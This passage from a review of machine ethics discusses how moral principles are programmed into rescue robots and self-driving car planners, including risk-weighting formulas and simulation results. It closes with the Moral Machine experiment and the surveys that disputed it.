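As Danaher describes it, the algorithm sets aside every 0.20. This leaves only 0.99s on each side, so the car picks at random and hits the three half the time. If the algorithm instead sets aside just one 0.20 from each row, the lowest remaining figures are 0.99 and 0.20, and the car always hits the one. Philosophers call the second version leximin. A programmer could easily switch between the two versions without realising that the choice between them is an old dispute.

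The case for a lottery is that each of the four people stands to lose his own life, and nobody suffers the combined loss of three. If every claim is equally strong, fairness seems to require an equal chance for each person. The usual reply begins with one person on each side, where a coin toss is clearly fair. If two more people are added to one side and the coin still decides, their presence has made no difference, which seems inconsistent with treating their claims as equal. Katharina Rasmussen notes, in a paper that Keeling cites, that some philosophers use this argument to defend saving the greater number without adding claims together.

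A weighted lottery is a compromise that would spare the group of three with a probability of three in four. If everyone the car hits dies, the expected number of deaths is 1 for always sparing the three, 1.5 for the weighted lottery and 2 for a coin flip. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, lists philosophers for and against weighted lotteries. He warns against resisting a conclusive argument for saving the greater number merely because the conclusion sounds utilitarian.

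Bradley also points out that saving the greater number is a rule about the final action, while tossing a coin is partly a rule about how to decide. Investigators could therefore tell from the outcome of a crash whether a car had followed the first rule, but to check the second they would need a record of the car's random draw. The reply about added people is persuasive when the groups are unequal. When they are equal, a lottery still has one advantage over a fixed default such as "steer left", because the default would put the risk on whoever tends to be on that side of the road.

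### Five designs for a rescue robot

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested programmed principles on a different kind of conflict, in which a robot ordered to rescue one person meets others on the way. The simulation is a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns the robot one victim. The robot must reach a victim within 45 time units to save him, can carry two people at once, and breaks a rule whenever it enters a hazard zone.

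They compared five robot designs. The amoral robot heads straight for the assigned victim. The utilitarian robot also picks up other people nearby if this raises its score. The deontic robot goes only for its assigned victim but avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic robot picks up others and avoids hazards. The "dutiful" robot does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

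Each design ran on the same 1,000 random maps under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still broke the rule.

| Design | Broke the hazard rule | Saved assigned victim, slow hazards | Saved assigned victim, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Yes | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
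| Deontic | Never | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Never | Low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Never | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards were slow, the deontic robot completed its assignment more often than the amoral robot, whose only goal was to do so. The amoral robot did worse because its direct route through the hazards took longer than a detour, so the result had little to do with ethics. Without the delay, the amoral robot saved its assigned victim every time.

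The last two designs have the same moral foundations but behaved very differently. In an example from the paper, the robot has orders to rescue John and passes near Sheila. The utilitarian-deontic robot compares its current score with its score after picking her up. Carrying a victim earns 50 points and each time unit subtracts one, so if she is five moves away, the detour gains 45 points. John's death would subtract 100 points, but the calculation ends when Sheila is on board, before his deadline runs out. The dutiful robot checks John's deadline first, fetches him, and then picks up a third victim, Max.

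Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate dimension of moral behaviour, but a simpler explanation of their results is that the utilitarian part of these designs is shortsighted. With no delay in the hazards, the dutiful robot saved 1.540 victims on average and the utilitarian-deontic robot saved 1.361. A robot that really maximised rescues could not do worse than one under an additional restriction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planning ahead than about utilitarianism. The comparison is also less clean because the dutiful robot could make only one extra rescue per mission. A fairer test of commitment would use maps where abandoning John saves two other people, and would give both robots the same foresight.

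### What formalising a theory achieves

Writing a moral principle as a program forces people to specify things that a philosophical argument can leave vague, such as what counts as a means and whether refraining is a cause. It also lets them check the program's behavior exhaustively. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot governed by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put not harming people first, obedience second and self-preservation third. They had software try every possible ranking of two or three available tasks. Whenever the robot broke the third law, all its other options broke the first or second. This proves that the program follows Asimov's laws, but not that a robot should follow them.

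Turning a theory into a program also requires interpretation. In *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), the algorithm named after Kant never changes the car's planned course, whoever is in the way. Lindner and Bentzen's *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) instead starts from Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means, and offers more than one reading of "means". This is much closer to Kant, who did not consider keeping to a planned course a duty. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* likewise derives three programs from utilitarianism. One minimises deaths among all sentient beings, another minimises human deaths, and the third maximises years of human life, so each could steer a car in a different direction.

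Even the boundary between theories can depend on the inputs. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A self-driving car could ram him and deflect the skid, killing him but saving the crowd. If harm is all that matters, the car must ram him, yet Keeling thinks it may brake instead. He points out that a program could reach this verdict and still maximise expected utility, if its values distinguish killing people from letting them die. The same method works in the footbridge case. An extra −9 for killing someone as a means lowers the score for pushing from 4 to −5, below the −4 for refraining, and leaves the score for diverting unchanged. The program's verdicts would then match the doctrine of double effect in both cases, but only because somebody chose the number to produce that result.

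Yaacov observes that machine-ethics systems with more than one theory still apply only one to each decision and need a further criterion to select it. HERA can report that its principles conflict, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot should then hesitate and ask people what they think is right.

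## Predicting harm and sharing out risk

HERA and similar programs start from a list of consequences written by a person. A machine in a street or a care home has to work out the consequences itself and can rarely be certain of them. Some designers have therefore built machines that estimate how each available action would affect everyone nearby and then compare the estimates.

### Robots that simulate before they act

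*Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, introduced the scenario in which a robot must keep a "human" out of a hole. In the experiments, one small wheeled robot was the rescuer and others stood for people who did not know about the hole. The rescuer had a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Before moving, it simulated each possible action and scored the results, counting a fall into the hole as worse than a bump. It then took the action with the least bad result for the human, or, if the human was equally safe whatever it did, the action that was safest for itself.

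This worked with one human. The rescuer left its own route and drove into the path of the other robot, which was programmed to avoid obstacles and so turned away from the hole. The behaviour followed from the simulations and the scores, without a written rule about blocking people who walk towards holes.

The team then sent two humans towards the hole at once. In 14 of 33 trials, the rescuer saved neither. It kept repeating its simulations and had no memory of its last choice, so a small change in the positions could make it switch from one human to the other. In these trials it went back and forth until both had fallen in. In most of the others it saved one, and occasionally it saved both.

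Going to either human was acceptable, but the robot had no reason to stick to its choice, so a better moral principle would not have helped much. A designer could add a penalty for switching targets, but if the penalty is too large, the robot will not switch even when it should, for example when the first human turns away from the hole unaided.

### Constraints, costs and claims

Many self-driving cars also choose by looking ahead. Several times a second, their software searches for the steering and braking that will give the lowest total cost over the next few seconds without breaking certain constraints. Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and two colleagues pointed out in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017) that a constraint works like a deontological duty, and a cost like a harm in consequentialism, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

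When a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line, what the car does depends on how its software treats the line. If the line is a constraint, the car waits until the van leaves, but if crossing it only carries a penalty, the car goes round the van once the road is clear. Most people would want a penalty for crossing the line and a constraint against hitting a pedestrian. But when harm is unavoidable, a constraint against hitting anyone rules out every action, just as Scheutz's filter did. Engineers usually deal with this by letting the software break the constraint at an enormous penalty. This turns the duty not to hit anyone into a penalty too, and somebody has to decide how large it is.

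Katherine Evans and colleagues proposed an "ethical valence theory" in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Under this theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. The strength of a claim depends on the harm the person faces and on their "valence", a ranking meant to reflect whom society wants to protect. The car responds to these claims according to a moral profile. One profile favours the road user with the highest valence as long as the car's passengers are not at severe risk. The theory does not specify which profile or ranking to use, which makes it adaptable, though German law would forbid a ranking based on age or gender.

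### How one planner chooses a path

The most complete attempt to turn such ideas into driving software comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that applies the same principles in every situation, from following a cyclist to facing an imminent crash. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects some of the formulas and adds more tests.

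The planner works in four steps, which it repeats every tenth of a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk each would create for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
4. It starts to follow the cheapest of these.

A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour takes roughly two seconds to stop. The planner's two-second horizon therefore covers a whole emergency stop in a city but not on a motorway. Geisslinger reports that longer horizons took more computing time without improving the results much.

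Risk here is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the estimated harm, H. A neural network predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second, giving a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The planner calculates the probability from how much of that spread the car would overlap. This probability covers only uncertainty about how other road users will move, not errors in detecting them.

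The harm estimate begins with the change in speed that a crash would cause. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv = mB / (mA + mB) × √(vA² + vB² − 2·vA·vB·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour runs into the back of a cyclist doing 15, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 kilometres an hour and the car's by only 2. The planner converts each figure into harm with

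H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − cₐ))

where cₐ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and his co-authors fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection. H is the probability of at least a serious injury on a standard medical scale, so p × H can be read as the chance that somebody is seriously hurt. Age and gender play no part.

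The planner now has a risk for every moment of a path and keeps only the highest, because the moments are not independent. A cyclist who is too close at one moment will usually be too close at the next.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The car sorts paths into four levels of validity. The lowest level contains paths the car physically cannot follow, such as those with too tight a turn. Above it are paths with a collision, then paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and finally valid paths. Among valid paths, the car weighs risk against comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it considers only risk.

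The EU's expert group had doubted that a car could switch from ordinary driving to special rules for dilemmas. This design needs no such rules because it shares out risk in the same way at both levels. It does have a milder switch, in that arriving on time no longer counts once no acceptable path remains.

The risk limit has to be above zero, because a car allowed no risk could never drive. Geisslinger illustrates the effect of a limit with a simulated car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes, accepting more risk the further its speed falls below its target. With a limit of one in ten million, overtaking is no longer a valid path, so the car stays behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about scooters.

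The limit is easy to misread because it applies to each two-second plan, not to a whole journey. An hour contains 1,800 such periods, so a car that always drove exactly at a limit of one in ten million would seriously injure someone about once every 5,600 hours. That is far too often for a fleet of any size. Actual risks would usually be well below the limit, but a regulator would still have to check the total.

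### Four ways of counting risk

The remaining question is how to compare paths that endanger different people. A path that passes further from a cyclist may pass closer to a lorry. The planner uses four measures, where Rᵢ is the risk to road user i and n is the number of road users:

Bayes = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Equality = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users

Maximin = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1

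Responsibility = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and below 1

The Bayes cost is utilitarian and falls when the total risk falls. The equality cost falls when risks are more alike. The maximin cost looks at the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. Leben's version of maximin compared people's chances of survival, so it has a different input, although Leben himself was one of the thesis's examiners. The responsibility cost reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger. The complete formula is

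risk cost = wB × Bayes + wE × Equality + wM × Maximin − (wB / n) × Responsibility

where the three w's are weights. The 2022 preprint has a misprint here. It repeats the Bayes cost where the responsibility cost belongs, and since the two have the same weight and opposite signs, they would cancel out.

The division by n appears only in the thesis. It lets the first and last terms combine into (wB / n) × (1 − rᵢ) × Rᵢ for each person, which is never negative. Without it, a person's risk would count as a benefit whenever rᵢ exceeded 1/n, so in a scene with three road users the formula would favor endangering anyone more than one-third responsible. Geisslinger and his co-authors wanted to rule out this kind of punishment.

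The power γ, which also looks like a technical detail, determines when a modest increase in the worst possible injury can outweigh a large reduction in someone's risk. Harms are much larger numbers than risks because they have not been multiplied by a small probability, and raising them to the power γ shrinks them to a comparable size. With γ = 7, for example, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.008 and a harm of 0.6 becomes 0.028.

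### A cyclist and an oncoming car

Suppose a self-driving car is coming up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Path A passes close to the cyclist, while Path B moves out towards the oncoming car. The figures are invented and simplify the equality cost, which the real planner calculates from the separate risks in each possible collision.

| | Self-driving car | Cyclist | Oncoming car | Bayes | Equality |
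|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |
| Path B | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 |

The Bayes cost is lower for path A, because the three risks add up to 0.018 instead of 0.020. The equality cost is lower for path B, because the cyclist no longer bears nearly all the danger. If the worst injury anyone could suffer is the same on both paths, so is the maximin cost.

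With equal weights, path B has a much lower total cost. Path A has the lower total only if the Bayes cost has more than eleven times the weight of the equality cost. These risks are far above any limit that Geisslinger tested, so neither path would be valid, and the car would choose between them without considering delay. In practice, it should have slowed down earlier and stayed behind the cyclist.

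Now suppose the cyclist has just ridden through a red light. The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach while obeying the law. If a collision would happen outside the cyclist's lawful area, he is at least partly responsible. If his r is 0.5, the Bayes and responsibility costs add up to 0.0033 for path A and 0.0060 for path B. With equal weights for Bayes and equality, the car still chooses path B. With the weights Geisslinger later took from a survey, about 0.53 and 0.12, it would switch to path A once the cyclist's r passed about 0.25, and his risk would then be four times as high.

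Some people will find that fair. They can argue that other road users should not suffer for his offence, and that pedestrians might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars, knowing the cars will stop. But the boy who runs into the road after his ball has also broken the rules. A designer might want to exempt children, but that would mean treating people differently by age, which German law arguably forbids. Using the reachable area to judge responsibility can also give the wrong answer. In Geisslinger's example, a driver swerves to avoid a vehicle that the self-driving car's sensors cannot detect, so he appears responsible for a danger he did not create.

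The planner also assigns a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, depending on the vehicle's mass, since heavy vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic. This is easier to defend because it gives cyclists and pedestrians extra weight without judging who behaved badly.

The equality cost has its own defect, because endangering whoever is safest can lower it. If one path puts a car at a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist at 0.016, a second path that raises only the car's risk, to 0.002, has a higher Bayes cost (0.0090 instead of 0.0085) but a lower equality cost (0.014 instead of 0.015). With equal weights, the planner chooses the second path, although it is worse for one person and better for nobody. With two road users, this happens whenever the equality cost has more than half the weight of the Bayes cost. The equal weights in the original simulations therefore have this problem,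 but the survey weights avoid it.

### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. With equal weights, their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

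Geisslinger repeated the comparison using the survey weights and tried each principle by itself. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user.

| Planner | Self-driving car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
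| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved the total harm, since avoiding a collision usually helps both sides. The combined planner cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists to less than half of what it was under the selfish planner, while the total hardly changed. In Geisslinger's figures, the harm to people in other vehicles rose by about twice as much as the harm to the self-driving car, although he describes the change as a shift of harm to the self-driving car.

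The combination looks less impressive when compared with single principles. The Bayes principle alone gave a slightly lower total and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well. Equality protected them best but left the car much worse off. Maximin did badly for everyone, including the vulnerable people it might seem to favour. Its choices depend mainly on speed and hardly at all on how likely a crash is. There were few crashes, so small differences between the planners mean little, but these results are not a strong reason to add maximin to Bayes.

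The limit on acceptable risk made a bigger difference than the choice between the selfish and combined planners. When Geisslinger added a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73. This increase is probably a result of the simulation, where other vehicles follow fixed paths and never react. A car that slows down for safety can be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real traffic.

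The fixed traffic also prevented any test of the responsibility cost, because the duty to avoid a collision always falls on the self-driving car if nobody else can react. There is therefore no evidence about the effects of this measure, the most controversial of the four. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult. In a 2023 competition on the same simulation platform, the winning planners solved 36 to 50% of the problems.

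The prototype would have missed its deadline of 100 milliseconds. It needed about 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and calculate their lawful areas, plus about 2.7 milliseconds for each path. Faster code and parallel processing should make it fast enough. The ethical formula took about 0.1% of the computing time that the new methods added, and estimating risks took nearly all the rest.

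### Who sets the weights?

The original paper leaves the weights and the acceptable risk open, and says that a social consensus should settle them. Geisslinger's thesis takes its weights from the average answers of 247 people in an online survey: 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Most respondents were men in their twenties, largely from Germany. He recognises that an average is a compromise and not a consensus, since few participants may accept it.

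Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version, *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, in 2023. Later that year, the journal published a critique by Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

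The second objection is right that the principles conflict. In some of the simulated scenarios, the best paths under two principles were on average more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. But such conflict is not necessarily a fault. Geisslinger combines the principles because each gives strange results by itself. Under equality alone, for example, certain and severe injury to two people would be better than a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. Combining principles in this way resembles Ross's view that duties have no fixed order.

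However, combining principles shifts the moral decision to the choice of weights. Telling someone that equality counts for 11.7% does little to explain why the car passed so close to the cyclist. Keeling's doubts about applying Rawls to crashes also apply to this planner, and Rawls's theory doesn't help decide whether maximin should have a weight of 0.35 or 0.05. In this respect, the first objection seems fair too.

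Geisslinger's 2023 thesis partly defends the planner. He writes that philosophers look for consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. He also proposes that makers could report how their software meets ethical requirements, or that regulators could test cars in scenarios where the principles conflict. Testing looks more promising because it would work whatever method a car's maker had used.

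### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from the information available to the self-driving car. Suppose the car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car rates the manoeuvre as safe based on the measured gap and its own plan, but the other driver has not seen the car coming.

They argue that two road users can face different risks because one may suffer more in a crash or know less about what the other will do. They write that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. This criticism is unfair on harm, since the planner calculates a separate harm for each party from mass and protection, but the planner does ignore differences in knowledge.

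Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about the self-driving car's movements. It can then minimise one of three risk measures: "egoistic", which uses only the risk from the car's perspective; "altruistic", which uses only the risks from the others' perspectives; and "collective", which averages the two. They tested these in 683 scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merging lanes and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. For the altruistic and collective versions, they set other drivers' uncertainty to low, moderate or high.

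Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The average distance the car travelled in the same time changed by less than 2%. Pure altruism gave the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

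The change also affected individual manoeuvres. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let the vehicle pass first. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. Otherwise it slowed down and took a larger gap, much as good human drivers do when they are unsure whether someone has seen them.

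The percentages measure the planner's estimate of risk, not injuries or crashes, so it is not surprising that a planner built to minimise the collective cost does well. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, giving everyone in a scene the same level, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. A more serious problem is that the other vehicles followed fixed paths, as in the Munich tests. A real driver who has not noticed a car may move into it or brake in panic, but the simulated drivers could do neither, so their uncertainty could not cause a crash. The experiment shows that a car can drive more considerately with little disadvantage to itself, but it does not yet show that this makes anyone safer.

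### Learning to drive within a risk budget

A planner that compares explicit paths needs somebody to choose how much a unit of risk counts against a minute of delay. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use reinforcement learning instead, with a separate budget for risk. Their agent, EthicAR, earns rewards for making progress, keeping a suitable speed and driving smoothly. It also accumulates an ethical cost, made up of the Munich planner's Bayes, equality and maximin terms without the responsibility term. Training looks for a way of driving that

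maximises expected reward, subject to expected ethical cost ≤ η

where η is the budget. A penalty on the ethical cost grows as long as the agent is over budget and shrinks when it is under. This is closer to a constraint in Thornton and Gerdes's sense than to an ordinary cost, although it limits the average and not each manoeuvre.

Danger is rare in normal traffic, so the ethical cost was close to zero at most moments of training and the agent had little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made the agent revisit surprising and high-cost moments more often. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars in American cities and tested it on 75 others. The table compares this agent with a selfish version and with a conventional learning agent that has no ethical cost.

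| Agent | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, budget 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, budget 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish, budget 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical, budget 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that reducing the risk to others also protects the car. This holds for the tighter budget in the table and for one in between, but with the loosest budget the selfish version kept the car safer. The results also varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.074 for the average risk to others of 0.071. It is still plausible that protecting others and protecting the car are often compatible, because a wider gap makes both safer. The two aims conflict mainly when the car is between two road users and can move away from one only by approaching the other.

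Using a budget seems to have mattered. When Li and Okhrin instead subtracted the same ethical cost from a conventional agent's reward, the risk to others was 0.158, hardly better than the selfish version's 0.164. Of the agents they compared during training, only EthicAR settled within its budget.

In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The conventional agent tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room. EthicAR stayed behind, although it had no rule about cyclists and gave their safety no extra weight. However, the risk estimates for pedestrians and cyclists came from their recorded movements with some random noise added. A real car would have to predict those movements, which is hard for people on foot.

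A learned driver is also harder to inspect. With the Munich planner, an investigator could recover the risks and weights behind the path the car took. EthicAR's weights appear only in the cost function used to train it, and what it learned is spread across a neural network. To find out how it treats a cyclist compared with an oncoming car, a regulator would have to put it in that situation many times and measure the gap it leaves each of them.

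## Experiments on what people want machines to do

Geisslinger took the weights for his planner from 247 people, most of them men in their twenties. Psychologists have asked similar questions of far more people, millions in one case, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They put the survey online in June 2016 as a "serious game", which eventually ran in ten languages. Each decision was a version of the brake-failure case. The player saw one drawing of the car staying on course and one of it swerving. A group of one to five characters died in one drawing and a different group died in the other. The player clicked on the preferable outcome and had no third option.

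A session consisted of 13 of these forced choices. Two focused on each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The remaining one was entirely random. The program varied three other factors throughout: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine factors combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, so players almost never saw the same one twice.

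For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the difference an attribute makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. For age it is

P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49

If one side is young and the other old, exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to one. Since they differ by 0.49, players spared the young about 74.5% of the time, which is (1 + 0.49) / 2, and the old about 25.5%.

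The share of players who prefer to spare the young may be higher or lower than 74.5%. Everyone might spare them about three times out of four, with other factors deciding the rest, or 49% of players might always spare them while the others in effect toss a coin (0.49 + 0.51 / 2 = 0.745). The first population broadly agrees about age and the second is split, but the AMCE is the same for both. Because it is an average over millions of generated scenes, the AMCE is also a poor guide to any particular one, such as a child crossing against the light in front of a car that could instead hit an old man crossing legally.

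The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured people who were crossing legally, and to some extent women, the fit and people of high status. Their preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics for policymakers. German law, however, forbids cars to act on the preference for the young.

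The players were self-selected, and most of those who answered a demographic survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. However, none of the nine preferences reversed when the researchers split the 492,921 people in the analysis of individual differences by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. When they reweighted the American answers to match the census, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for passengers versus pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for differences the census doesn't measure between people who choose to play a game about fatal crashes and those who don't.

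### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and represented each by its nine AMCEs. They standardised each AMCE to show how far a country was above or below the average for that factor, then measured the distance between countries across all nine. They grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly makes the merger that least increases the variation within groups.

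Countries fell into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern players also cared less about putting humans before pets and more about sparing women and fit people. The same clusters appeared among players who looked only at the pictures, so translation does not explain them.

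Standardising makes the clusters look further apart than they are. It gives a weak preference as much influence on the grouping as a strong one. It also records only differences from the average, so an Eastern country with a low score for age can still favour the young. Some countries also had small samples. The smallest had 101 people, who would have made only about 200 choices focused on age if each played one session.

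Some differences between countries seem too consistent to be noise. Players in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, and those in countries with more economic inequality made a bigger distinction between rich and poor characters. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more people break rules without punishment. But a carmaker that applied this last finding would make jaywalking more dangerous in Germany than in a poorer country.

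### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine did not let people answer that a difference between two groups should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. Their main study used samples chosen to resemble the populations of the United States (1,174 people) and Britain (1,178). They asked about one feature at a time, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. They randomly assigned participants to see either only those two answers or also a third, to treat both groups equally.

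When people had to choose between two answers, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, a useful replication in a much better sample. When a third answer allowed equal treatment, most people chose it on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. For example, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save women, but 97.9% of those with the third option wanted equal treatment. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

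In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features. That result is little evidence about age by itself, because the second car considered age together with gender and status, so somebody who would favour children but not executives had good reason to reject it.

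Awad and all his original co-authors replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, which could also be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" and would then sound much worse. They said the more neutral wording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The wording probably had an effect, but it may not account for the whole drop, because the two studies also recruited people in different ways.

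They also argued that Moral Machine players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it and chosen by some other feature. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. That is true, but Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that people don't choose this way. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If 87.7% would save women when forced to choose and 97.9% want equality when allowed that option, then at least 85.6% of people would give both answers (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). When the equal option is missing, hardly any of them choose at random; they use gender as a tie-breaker, though they do not want a car to use it.

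The reply included new data from sliders that 585,531 Moral Machine users had adjusted after their 13 choices. A user could put a slider in the middle to say that a feature should not count. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, staying on course, and passengers versus pedestrians. On social status, the same users' choices had favoured high-status characters. For species, number, age and obeying the law, most users moved the slider away from the middle.

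The two teams agree about numbers and that people reject discrimination by gender, fitness and status when they can say so. They disagree about age, and neither method settles the question. The sliders started at a position estimated from each user's earlier choices, and someone who has just spared several children may want to appear consistent. Bigman and Gray's participants had no such history, but one of the answers offered to them sounded kinder than the others.

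The dispute shows that a forced choice measures which way people lean when they must choose. An engineer who read the 87.7% as a demand for cars that favour women would misunderstand nearly everyone who gave that answer. The equality answer is also incomplete, because it rules out a reason for hitting one person instead of another but leaves open which of them the car should hit.

### Good cars for other people to own

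Moral Machine players viewed the scene from above, as outside observers, whereas earlier experiments had asked people to imagine sitting in the car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 Americans. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

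The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with someone else, such as a relative. On average they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. Their median rating of how likely they were to buy each car was 50 out of 100 for one that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties.

In the fourth experiment, people divided 100 points among several programs. A program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves. A program that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. Participants therefore had no general objection to buying a car that would sacrifice one person for ten, but they were less willing to buy one that would sacrifice its passenger.

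In arguing for a mandatory setting, Gogoll and Müller assumed that owners would protect themselves if they could, and these answers support that assumption. But the surveys suggest that a mandatory setting would be unpopular. Support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law meant to save lives could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer in every other respect.

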